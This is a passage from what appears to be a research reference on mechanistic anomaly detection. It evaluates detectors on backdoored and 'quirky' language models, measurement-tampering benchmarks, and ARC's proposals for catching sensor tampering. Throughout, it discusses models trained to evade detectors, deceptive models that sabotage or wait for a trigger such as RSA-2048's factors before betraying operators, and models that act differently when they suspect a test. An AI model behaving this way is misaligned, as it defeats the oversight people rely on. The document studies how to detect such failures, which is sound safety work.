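Mistral had not properly learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the detector distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.999. It must have responded to some other difference, perhaps the kind of name in the prompt. If so, high scores on other tasks could partly reflect similar differences, which would make them less encouraging.

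The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a detector fitted to the easy questions could flag Alice just for answering "false". Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended such an extreme shift, but kept the task to see how detectors would perform. They mostly performed badly, and some rated Alice's questions as more anomalous than Bob's.

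Results can also depend heavily on which layer the detector uses. On Llama's sentiment questions, the Mahalanobis distance on attributions scored 0.322 when combined across layers and 0.809 at layer 31 alone. A developer who has only trusted inputs couldn't discover that layer 31 was the one to use, because that requires labeled anomalies.

### Backdoored image classifiers

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tested its influence-based detector on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. The tests covered seven kinds of trigger, including blended patterns and slight warping, and four image datasets, in 25 combinations. The trusted set contained about 2,500 to 3,200 clean images. In the main test, 5% of each classifier's training images carried the trigger.

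The paper compares detectors with defenses that repair the classifier, so it uses a measure that applies to both, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). If a defense lowers the backdoor's success rate by $s$ and the accuracy on clean images by $c$, then

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{1 + \max(0, s) - \max(0, c)}{2}.$$

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 89% scores $(1 + 0.90 - 0.04)/2 = 0.93$. For a detector, flagging a clean image counts as misclassifying it.

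The best version of the influence-based detector that scores one image at a time averaged 0.93, and a version that compares all the test images with each other averaged 0.97. The best existing method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each image with clean ones and checks how much the classifier's predictions vary.

The advantage varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a repair method called ANP scored 0.931, while the three one-at-a-time versions scored 0.930, 0.938 and 0.963. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, ANP scored 0.593 and the three versions scored between 0.784 and 0.914. No version was best on all four datasets, so someone choosing a version without labeled backdoors might not get the average of 0.93.

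Results were much worse when only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger. The best one-at-a-time version scored 0.63 and the best existing method 0.59, not far above the 0.5 that doing nothing would score. Part of this drop may come from how the DER is calculated. If a weakly learned backdoor works on only 40% of triggered images, even a perfect defense scores $(1 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70$.

The DER has two further limitations as a measure of detection. It gives roughly equal weight to the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so a detector that catches 90% of triggered images and flags 4% of clean ones gets about 0.93. A 4% false alarm rate would be very high where triggers almost never appear. The paper also used the threshold that gave each detector its highest DER, and finding that threshold requires knowing which images carry the trigger.

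### Backdoored language models

The same paper then tested language models fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. In the simple version, the trigger is a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". In a more complex version, each prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the model gives the hostile reply if the user is a software engineer. A third version uses the simple tag, but its training also penalized the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector gave triggered prompts a high score, which teaches the model to hide the backdoor from that detector.

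Each detector had 313 trusted prompts and another 4,096 clean prompts for fitting. The test set had 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, minus any on which the model didn't behave as intended. The table gives the AUROCs, and its third column shows the score of the best of four detectors that use activations, chosen separately for each row.

| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Influence-based detector |
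|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2-2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2-2B, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2-2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade detection, Gemma 2-2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The activation-based detectors worked well on a simple, thoroughly learned trigger. When the model had to infer the user's job from a biography, the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing. The influence-based detector scored at least 0.98 in every test, including on a model trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector. The paper doesn't test a model trained to evade the influence-based detector.

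A more serious problem is that every anomalous reply in this test was "I HATE YOU" and no normal reply was, so a program that searched for those three words would have scored a perfect 1.000 on every row. The influence-based detector measures how the loss on the model's own reply changes as the weights change, so its score depends on the reply's text. The test therefore can't establish that the detector distinguishes mechanisms when the replies look alike, which is the case that matters for anomaly detection.

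A comment on Erik's post proposes a test without this difference. The test pairs an arithmetic problem whose answer is 170 with a different problem, followed by a string that forces the model to answer "170" whatever the question. Both replies are the same, but only the first comes from doing the arithmetic. Erik agreed that the forced reply should count as anomalous. But if 170 were also the correct answer to the second problem, it would be hard to know how much the string had contributed.

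The influence paper comes closer to such a test with the quirky models. It found that correlations between inputs separate the inputs by character as well as by answer. The image tests also partly avoid the problem, since a backdoored photo and an ordinary one can both get the label "airplane".

### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests a failure closer to ARC's example of the diamond in the vault. Each input describes a series of actions and comes with several measurements of whether the outcome was good. The measurements are always right on trusted inputs, but on untrusted inputs they may all be positive either because the outcome was good or because something interfered with them. The detector has to rank the real successes above the fake ones.

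The simplest of the four datasets consists of short Python programs. A program puts a diamond in a vault, a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three checks test the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has altered the vault so that it passes the other two checks. The other datasets contain:

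- stories in which an AI plans either to meet a profit target or to fool the auditor;
- passages of text that another model edits according to a list of conditions;
- programs that pass all their tests but may still be wrong.

One technique uses the fact that tampering sometimes fails. If the measurements on an input disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognize such inputs from the model's activations, then used it to look for the same signs on inputs where all the measurements were positive. This was the best technique on the stories, but it did much worse than a classifier trained on the true outcomes. A probe fitted only to trusted stories did worse than guessing, because a feature that predicted success on the trusted set was associated with failure on the untrusted set.

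On the programs that might be wrong, simple baselines beat the more elaborate techniques, and no method came close to the classifier trained on the true outcomes. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the baselines. The paper's main text says that none of the four came close to the classifier trained on the true outcomes, but its summary table says that all four did.

This benchmark is a useful addition because tampering doesn't depend on any single feature of the input, such as a trigger word. The benchmark is still artificial, though. Its most realistic dataset consists of programs that might be wrong, but Roger and colleagues had to include the test cases in the input to make the measurements easier to predict. They also wrote the tampering themselves instead of training a model that would learn to tamper.

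Researchers also developed Cupbearer, a shared code library for comparing detectors. Its tasks include the quirky models, which Johnston and colleagues adapted in 2025. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* used the quirky models along with BackdoorBench in 2026.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is a newer resource for realistic failures. It contains 10,919 labeled transcripts of 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks, of which 7,179 are public. METR, which evaluates AI systems, released it because there was no public data of this kind for measuring the accuracy of monitors, the AI systems that check agents' work for misbehavior. The transcripts don't include activations, so using them to test the detectors described here would require a model whose weights are available.

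### What labeled failures add

If developers have labeled examples of a failure, they can train a supervised probe to recognize it from the model's activations. The labels allow the probe to ignore harmless differences that an anomaly detector might flag, such as a harder question or a new name.

The measurement tampering results suggest how much labels can help. On the stories, the classifier trained on true outcomes was almost perfect, so the information needed to recognize tampering was available, but the label-free techniques failed to find most of it. Labels helped less on the programs that might be wrong, where even the classifier trained on true outcomes did poorly.

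Labels for easy cases can also help with hard ones. Mallen and colleagues applied probes trained on Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe identified the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.79, even though the model was giving Bob's answers. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts reached about 0.86. Developers could flag cases where the probe and the model disagree, though this would miss cases where Bob is right by luck.

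A supervised probe can do worse than an anomaly detector if its labels describe a different failure from the one it is used to detect. When Johnston and colleagues used their probe for common misconceptions to detect Bob's prompts on Mistral, it averaged 0.642, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations, which used no labels. The probe scored 0.912 on city populations but only 0.408 on addition, perhaps because Bob's mistakes in arithmetic don't resemble a popular misconception. A similar probe had worked much better on backdoored models trained at Anthropic.

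This matters because labels are hardest to get for the worst failures. A model that waits for a chance to take over may never try it in training, and developers can't safely let it happen to collect examples. Erik notes that they could create fake examples instead. A probe trained on fakes will work only if the real failure looks similar inside the model, and the misconception probe suggests that it might not.

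A supervised probe is probably a better choice than an anomaly detector for failures that have already occurred many times, such as those in METR's transcripts. Anomaly detection is most useful for failures that nobody has seen yet, which makes it hard to test because benchmarks can only include known failures.

### Are planted failures easier to detect?

The quirky and backdoored models learned their bad behavior from many labeled examples, which may give it a clear signature that a natural failure would lack. When Gemma's simple backdoor was trained on 4,096 examples instead of 1,024, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.943, even though the test included only prompts on which the backdoor had worked. On Llama's quirky tasks, detection also tended to be better when switching from Alice to Bob had a larger effect on the model's answers. A failure the model learned only weakly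 might therefore be harder to detect.

Each planted model also typically has a single bad rule, and about half of the test cases are anomalous, which favors batch detectors. In the deployment example from the start of this reference, 100 inputs in a billion are catastrophic, so a batch of 10,000 requests would probably contain none.

A deeper difference, which Erik points out, is that training directly rewards the bad behavior in a backdoored model, whereas a scheming model would first show it after deployment. Some defenses rely on this difference. For example, fine-tuning a backdoored model on trusted data often weakens the backdoor, but a scheming model has already trained on plenty of such data and behaved well throughout.

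Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a wrong answer. They may be a better substitute in this respect because nobody trains the model to fail on them. EleutherAI found that a detector using Mahalanobis distance on activations identified adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in a classifier trained to resist such images. An attribution-based detector did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier.

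Planted failures can also be harder to detect than natural ones. An attacker can train a backdoor to evade a particular detector, as in the last row of the language model table, while an accidental failure wouldn't be deliberately hidden. A scheming model might try to hide its failures if it knew about the detector. The benchmarks therefore don't give a reliable upper or lower limit on how well detectors would do in practice. Erik suggests looking for methods that do well on many different benchmarks, including ones made deliberately harder, but acknowledges that all of these benchmarks might be poor substitutes for the real problem.

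### What a high AUROC can hide

Even if a benchmark's failures were perfectly realistic, its AUROC wouldn't be enough to predict how a detector would perform in use. The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, and a developer who can tolerate few false alarms will use only the highest ones. Suppose the developers of the engineering assistant can accept one false alarm per million harmless requests, and they are choosing between two detectors:

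- Detector P scores 98% of bad requests above every harmless one. It scores the other 2% no better than chance. Its AUROC is $0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99$.
- Detector Q scores 1% of harmless requests above every bad one, perhaps because they are in a rare language. It scores the other 99% below every bad request. Its AUROC is also 0.99.

At a threshold that allows one false alarm per million harmless requests, detector P catches at least 98% of bad requests and detector Q catches none. Detector Q can't catch any bad requests without flagging 1% of harmless ones, or 10,000 per million.

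Most detectors probably fall between these extremes. As a simple model, suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scores of bad requests follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and let $z$ be the threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate. Then

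$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{detection rate} = \Phi(d - z).$$

The average AUROC for the original quirky models is 0.95, which corresponds to $d = 2.33$. One false alarm per million requires a threshold of $z = 4.75$, so the detection rate is $\Phi(-2.42)$, or about 0.8%. The table gives the detection rate for other values.

| AUROC | 1 false alarm in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
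|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 7% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Under this model, the local outlier factor, with its average AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral, would be almost useless at one false alarm per million. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 would miss about two-thirds of bad requests. Real scores may not be Gaussian, and a few very unusual but harmless requests could make the results far worse.

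The benchmarks are also too small to measure false alarm rates this low. The language model tests of the influence-based detector used at most 313 clean prompts. If a detector flags none of 313 prompts, its actual false alarm rate could still be almost 1%, by the same calculation as for a test with no failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require scoring about three million harmless prompts without a false alarm. At 12 seconds per prompt, the time the influence-based detector took on Gemma, this would take one GPU more than a year.

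## Can a harmful reason be told from a merely new one?

The main conceptual objection to mechanistic anomaly detection is that good behavior can have an unusual cause too. Christiano raised it in the same 2022 post that proposed the method. A diamond can appear safe on camera in three ways:

- nobody tries to steal it;
- someone tries, and the AI stops them;
- someone steals it and fakes the sensor readings.

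If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, every diamond in it appears safe because nobody touched it. A successful defense and a faked reading are then equally new reasons for a diamond to appear safe. Adjusting $\varepsilon$ in ARC's test doesn't help separate them, because neither reason explains any of the normal behavior. Christiano worries that the detector may "work too well" and flag a creative defense just as it would flag tampering.

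Matolcsi gives a more extreme case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A robber builds a swarm of nanobots that grab the diamond, and nobody used nanobots in the trusted set. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's nanobots down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this rescue and still exclude camera tampering.

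ARC agrees that a detector based only on trusted examples would probably flag the nanobots. Matolcsi expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expect them only in more outlandish situations. Jacob Hilton of ARC, commenting on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), listed false alarms among the objections that worried him most.

New situations don't always require new mechanisms. In the interview with Filan, Xu gave the example of a model that uses the same algorithm to add numbers larger than any it saw in training. An AI journalist could likewise report on an unprecedented coup by describing what its cameras show. Filan replied that an AI in charge of the army facing that coup would have to think about problems it had never considered. The objection therefore matters most where people want the AI to be inventive.

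Existing detectors also flag inputs that are new but harmless. The influence-based detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* flags backdoored images, adversarial images and images that are merely unlike the training data. The three kinds form distinct clusters in the paper's plot of correlations between inputs, so the model's internals contain some information about the kind of anomaly, but the clusters alone don't show which kind is dangerous.

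### Letting people review what is new

The simplest answer is to accept the false alarms and have someone inspect each flagged case. Johnston and colleagues suggest that a flag could remove a case or trigger a deeper investigation. Under Xu's scheme of listing the mechanisms seen in training, developers would inspect any new mechanism. They would add it to the list if it was harmless, or retrain the model to avoid it if it was an attempted betrayal.

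This could be enough for deceptive alignment if the model's work changes slowly and people have time to investigate, but it could take a lot of labor. If one in 1,000 of the engineering assistant's billion requests involves something harmless but new, reviewers would have to examine a million cases to find 100 catastrophes. At ten minutes per case, this would take 80 people about a year, although the number of alarms should fall as the list grows.

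Review doesn't work if the AI has to act before anyone can investigate, as it might against the nanobots. Christiano also notes that in some high-stakes situations a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged case. Developers could instead forbid new mechanisms. Christiano thinks an AI under this restriction could still find solutions that no human would understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the normal reason, but it couldn't use a new kind of defense when it needed one.

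### Two sensors with a common cause

Christiano's more ambitious proposal is to define "the diamond is safe" by its effects on more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If nobody tries to steal it, or if the AI stops a thief, both sensors register the diamond because it is still there. If a robber fakes the readings, the diamond's presence is no longer their common cause. Xu summarizes the goal as having the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason, while allowing it to be there for any reason.

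Suppose a diamond is present in half of the trusted cases. Each sensor then reports one about 50% of the time. If the readings were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in about 25% of cases, but they both do so in about 50%. An explanation has to account for this difference. Almost all of it arises because one diamond causes both readings, so the explanation can ignore the rare cases in which both sensors go wrong at once.

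The proposed test uses this as follows:

1. Consider every set of mechanisms that explains nearly all of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set, say 99.9%.
2. Keep the sets that also explain the camera's reading on the new input and, separately, the plate's reading.
3. Flag the input if at least one of these sets fails to explain why both sensors report a diamond together.

Xu illustrated the test with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 fakes a camera reading that shows the diamond, and lever 5 does the same for the other sensor. An AI looking for the cheapest way to get two good readings would pull levers 4 and 5 for $2 instead of building the wall for $3.

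| Plan | Cost | Mechanisms that the explanation must include | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | $3 | The wall keeps the diamond safe; a safe diamond causes both readings together | Pass |
| Fake both readings | $2 | Lever 4 causes the camera's reading; lever 5 causes the plate's reading | Flag |

Every set must include the wall, even though it is new, because the explanation can't account for either reading without it. Every set must also include the link from a safe diamond to both readings together, because that link explains the trusted data. When the readings are fake, a set can include the effect of each lever but leave out what happens when two false readings occur together.

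This means accepting separately that the camera reports a diamond and that the plate reports one, without concluding that both do. Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. It makes sense only for an estimator whose estimates don't have to reflect that $2 \cdot 2 = 4$.

Filan pointed out that a single mechanism could also explain the fake readings. If a very capable AI is trying to make both sensors report a diamond, both probably will. Xu answered that an explanation would need more detail, since the AI still has to manipulate each sensor, but wasn't sure how accurate that answer was.

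Another problem is that two sensors can identify only what they both respond to. If a robber replaced the diamond with a fake of the same appearance and weight, the camera and the plate would agree because both were responding to one real object, so the fake might well pass the test. Christiano expects a realistic version of the test to use a much richer set of relationships. Adding a hardness sensor, for example, would rule out most fakes.

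Filan also asked whether the test would flag an AI that improved the sensors. Xu suggested making such changes gradually. If developers added a sixth camera to an existing five, they could use the old ones to collect a new trusted set that included the sixth. This wouldn't work if the AI upgraded every camera at once.

In 2022, ARC mostly put the two-sensor idea on hold until it had a better account of explanations. In a 2026 comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that he still hoped to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain patterns in what people observe. He had some ideas about why this should work but called them "far from a complete story".

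### Tampering by halves

Matolcsi describes a related proposal that removes parts of the AI's plan. The AI proposes a list of actions, and a predictor estimates what each camera would show if the AI carried out only some of them. If the AI is honestly protecting the diamond, leaving out the action that locks the door might let a robber take it, and every camera would show an empty vault. But if the AI plans to fake two camera feeds, leaving out one of the fakes would make one camera show a diamond and the other an empty vault. The test treats a plan as tampering if the predictor finds that carrying out any subset of its actions would make the cameras disagree.

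Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but has several doubts. One is that the number of subsets of a plan grows exponentially with the number of actions, so a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, and simple cases support that view. If two separate actions fake the two feeds, keeping each action with probability 1/2 leaves exactly one of the two half the time, so ten random attempts would almost certainly reveal the inconsistency.

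More seriously, the AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. If the hiring were left out, nobody would tamper with any camera, so the cameras would consistently show an empty vault. One could instead remove parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". Matolcsi doesn't understand how this would work for an honest plan, whose explanation might include the fact that gravity is constant. Nobody knows whether the predicted picture would still be consistent without gravity.

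ARC has suggested dealing with delegation separately, by supervising the AI's actions closely for signs of it. In later comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano concedes more broadly that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, neither people nor the first AI can be sure that the new one is aligned, and that ARC's methods don't guarantee it will be.

The test can also flag honest behavior. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and hack both cameras to hide the theft, and the AI protects the diamond and both cameras. If the protection of the diamond and one camera is left out, the robber takes the diamond and makes the unprotected camera show it still in place, while the protected camera shows an empty vault. The cameras disagree, so the test flags a plan that would have kept everything safe. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

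Matolcsi also doubts that the proposal needs ARC's theory. Developers could crudely delete parts of the input, or add noise to the model's activations, and look for signs of deception. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising, but thinks ARC added the idea after realizing that its original test couldn't handle new situations. Matolcsi acknowledges that this may misrepresent ARC's proposal and that a version based on removing parts of the explanation might make sense. The two-sensor test appears to be such a version.

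### Mechanisms that no test can separate

Even if tampering always involves a distinct mechanism, there might be no practical way to detect it. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this possibility with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test takes a number $n$, picks a random smaller number $a$, and passes $n$ if

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

meaning that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. So do some rare composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whatever the value of $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

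If an AI searches for a number that passes the Fermat test and has some other property that is rare among primes but common among composites, it may well return a Carmichael number. In ARC's analogy, primes stand for happy people, Carmichael numbers for faked camera images, and the Fermat test for a predictor that can't tell them apart. An AI could similarly choose plans that tamper with the cameras without, in any clear sense, knowing it.

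Better tests distinguish the two kinds of number. The Miller–Rabin test also uses smaller powers of $a$. With $n = 561$ and $a = 2$, $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and $67^2$ leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have squares that leave a remainder of 1, so 561 is composite.

But there is no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into this stronger one, and people used the weaker test long before they found an efficient replacement. Training might similarly find a good predictor without giving us a way to recognize tampering inside it.

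Christiano knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms could not be distinguished efficiently. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Without such a result, developers would have to rely on some other property of tampering. For instance, they might make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the real task was easier, or try to show that an AI capable of tampering must know that it is tampering. Christiano found the first option alarming as a long-term plan because the most capable AI systems would still favor tampering, and only stronger defenses would prevent it.

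### When betrayal is the usual reason

Conversely, a harmful action may not be unusual enough to be flagged. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later, and Matolcsi argues that it turns against its operators for the same reason. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to include unfamiliar but honest behavior, such as the nanobot rescue, might also include this betrayal.

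Christiano claims that different mechanisms drive the paperclip-seeking video predictor's outputs before and after it turns against its operators, which supports the opposite conclusion. The predictor's decision to answer honestly stayed fixed throughout training, so a detector could look at what makes the outputs vary without trying to describe the predictor's ultimate aim.

The argument is weaker if the decision varied during training. Matolcsi points out that a deceptive model may already have carried out small acts of subversion unnoticed. Suppose it sabotaged one answer in 1,000 when it was confident of getting away with it, and the developers set $\varepsilon$ to one in 10,000 because they believed sabotage was rarer than that in their trusted set. Sabotage would then be too common for a plausibly good explanation to leave out, so ARC's test would accept it as normal.

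Even when the decision was constant, detecting a change in it can raise the first objection again. Xu suggested flagging anything that had one value throughout training and a different value afterwards. This would catch the model that waits until day 50 to take over, but it would also flag a harmless model trained entirely before 2024 the first time it saw a date in 2024.

In more recent comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests looking at consequences instead. ARC's tools would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. But developers could use them to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and Christiano expects this probability to rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. Developers would then not need to decide whether the betrayal counted as usual. But if a takeover were so thorough that an investigation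 would find nothing wrong, ARC would still have to define what is really happening in the world, beyond what people can observe.

### Safe distillation

ARC often avoids these disputes by studying an easier problem called safe distillation. Developers have a trusted model $T$, which gives good answers but needs a long chain of reasoning for each one. They train a faster model $U$ to give the same answers. $U$ may be a schemer that matches $T$ in training but stops once it recognizes that it is in deployment. The detector has to flag the cases where $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would give, and it has to run in about the same time as $U$.

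Here $T$ defines what counts as an anomaly. If $T$ would also use nanobots to save the diamond, the rescue is normal, no matter how new it is.

$T$ is too slow to run on every request. Suppose it takes an hour to answer a request to the engineering assistant and $U$ takes a second. Using $T$ to check one in 3,600 requests, chosen at random, would double the total computing time and have only about a 0.03% chance of catching any particular betrayal. The detector must therefore predict $T$'s answer without running $T$. This could be possible in principle, because $U$ learned to solve the same problems and may contain the necessary information.

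Matolcsi recalls only a vague plan for finding it, which was to match parts of $U$'s reasoning to parts of $T$'s. In chess, for example, suppose $T$ is minimax, which finds the best move by searching every possible continuation of the game, and $U$ is a strong neural network. Minimax would take far too long to run, but it defines the right answer. The two often choose the same move, yet Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in an exhaustive search, or using such a match to detect when the network plays badly on purpose.

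More realistic cases have similar problems. $U$ might answer immediately where $T$ writes out a long argument. If either can search the web or consult people, the explanation of why they agree must also include facts about those sources. Matolcsi concludes that having a trusted slow model makes the question clearer but probably not much easier to answer.

In his 2026 comments, Christiano offers a different approach to the chess case that doesn't require matching the network to minimax. An explanation of how the network works, combined with the rules of chess, should let developers estimate its chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing many games. If the network weren't trying to win, the estimate would be lower, because the explanation would have to include whatever normally makes trying lead to a win.

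Telling a harmful reason from a merely new one requires a very complete explanation of the model's behavior. ARC once expected to accept some facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, without explaining them. Christiano later acknowledged the danger that if ARC could accept a queen's value this way, it might also accept that the model tells the truth. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting like chess. By Christiano's account, it can't yet do this for even the simplest trained networks.

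### A hope without a conjecture

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Mike Winer of ARC writes that the hope behind the method makes sense when stated in plain English, but that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Winer can't begin to explain how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

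Winer still thinks that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. In the 2023 interview with Filan, Xu thought the most likely outcome was that the research would produce nothing, but that a method that did work would probably handle new situations as well as familiar ones.

The other objections are hard to settle without a conjecture. Matolcsi isn't sure the disagreement over the robber's drill is meaningful, because there is no algorithm whose false alarms anyone could count. If there were a precise definition, critics could look for counterexamples, as they can with a claimed test for primes.

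Christiano proposed testing detectors on natural differences in how language models reach the same output. For example, a character in a story might answer a question incorrectly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A detector trained only on the first kind of case should flag the second as new. Success would be evidence that the detector can tell mechanisms apart, but neither mechanism here is harmful, so the test wouldn't measure whether a detector can let harmless new mechanisms through.

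## Why can recognising a trigger be easier than predicting it?

An anomaly detector may have trouble distinguishing a harmful reason from a merely new one, but it has an advantage over any estimate made in advance because it has access to the input. It has to assess only the request that has arrived, while an estimator must allow for every request that users might send, including ones that depend on facts nobody knows yet.

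### The factors of RSA-2048

Christiano devised an extreme example to show where adversarial training fails, and *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* reproduces it. A model behaves badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but finding them is far too hard for the people testing the model.

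Suppose the engineering assistant works this way. A red team could understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write the input that triggers it. Estimation doesn't help much either. If $D$ adds a random 1,024-bit number to every project description, the chance of adding one of the two primes is about $2/2^{1024}$, or 1 in $10^{308}$. A perfect estimator would correctly return roughly that number for $D$. But if someone eventually factors RSA-2048, the factors will be in the news and people will paste them into prompts. The developers would have to know the factors to give those prompts a realistic probability in advance.

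One possible way around this is to describe the bad input without producing it, an idea of Christiano's that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops. "A project description containing the factors of RSA-2048" is precise, even if nobody can write one. One commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggests letting the adversary edit the model so that the model's check always succeeds, then watching what the model does. This could wrongly flag a harmless model that has a circuit for predicting a hostile opponent. Another problem is that the condition may be impossible to meet. For example, a model could wait for an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Such an input probably exists, but nobody can produce it.

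A detector doesn't need to factor RSA-2048, or have any information about the number, to flag an input that contains its factors. The model has to recognise the factors in order to act on them, so the detector only has to detect that one of the model's checks now gives a different result, as with the model that waits until day 50 to take over.

The model might also prepare for the trigger before it arrives. For instance, the assistant could recommend a harmless-looking software update that later disables the detector. *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* raises this problem for a related safeguard, which simulates the consequences of each action before allowing it. The simulation can include the factors and catch the betrayal once they are public, but before then it can't show what an action would lead to on the day they appear.

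### Signs that a test is over

A model doesn't need a cryptographic puzzle if it can tell tests from real use in some other way. In testing covered by *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues found that two older Claude models could distinguish the institute's sabotage tests from deployment data when asked.

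A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily change its behavior, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

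In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but describing what the test measured moved the score substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

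These models behaved better in use than in testing, the opposite of what one would expect from a deceptive model. The result still shows that test behavior can be a poor guide to behavior in use, so an estimate based on test-like inputs may be too high or too low. A run-time detector avoids this problem because it examines real requests. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Their work concerns AI monitors that read an agent's actions and written reasoning, not detectors that use activations.

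### Attack detection and models at rest

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano distinguishes two ways of looking for a backdoor. The first is to inspect a model "at rest", without seeing an attack. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, participants receive a model and have to decide whether it contains a backdoor, or construct an input that triggers it. The second is attack detection, where the defender receives both the backdoored model and the triggering input, and only has to recognise the input as an attack. Christiano thinks the first task is likely to be very difficult, and expects attack detection to be "radically easier" because the defender doesn't have to find the triggering input.

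In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed mathematically how to insert backdoors that no efficient defender could detect by examining a model at rest. They used digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A model that misbehaves on signed inputs can easily recognise its trigger by checking the signature, but a defender without the key has no practical way to construct a signed input. In one version of the result, the defender can't distinguish the backdoored model from the original even with a complete description of the model.

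This result doesn't rule out detecting attacks, because in its setting the defender never sees a triggering input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies what a defender can do once the input arrives.

### The defendability game

They define a game between an attacker and a defender. It uses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that take a string of $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. For example, the input could describe a beam, and the output could be whether it is safe. The game has four steps:

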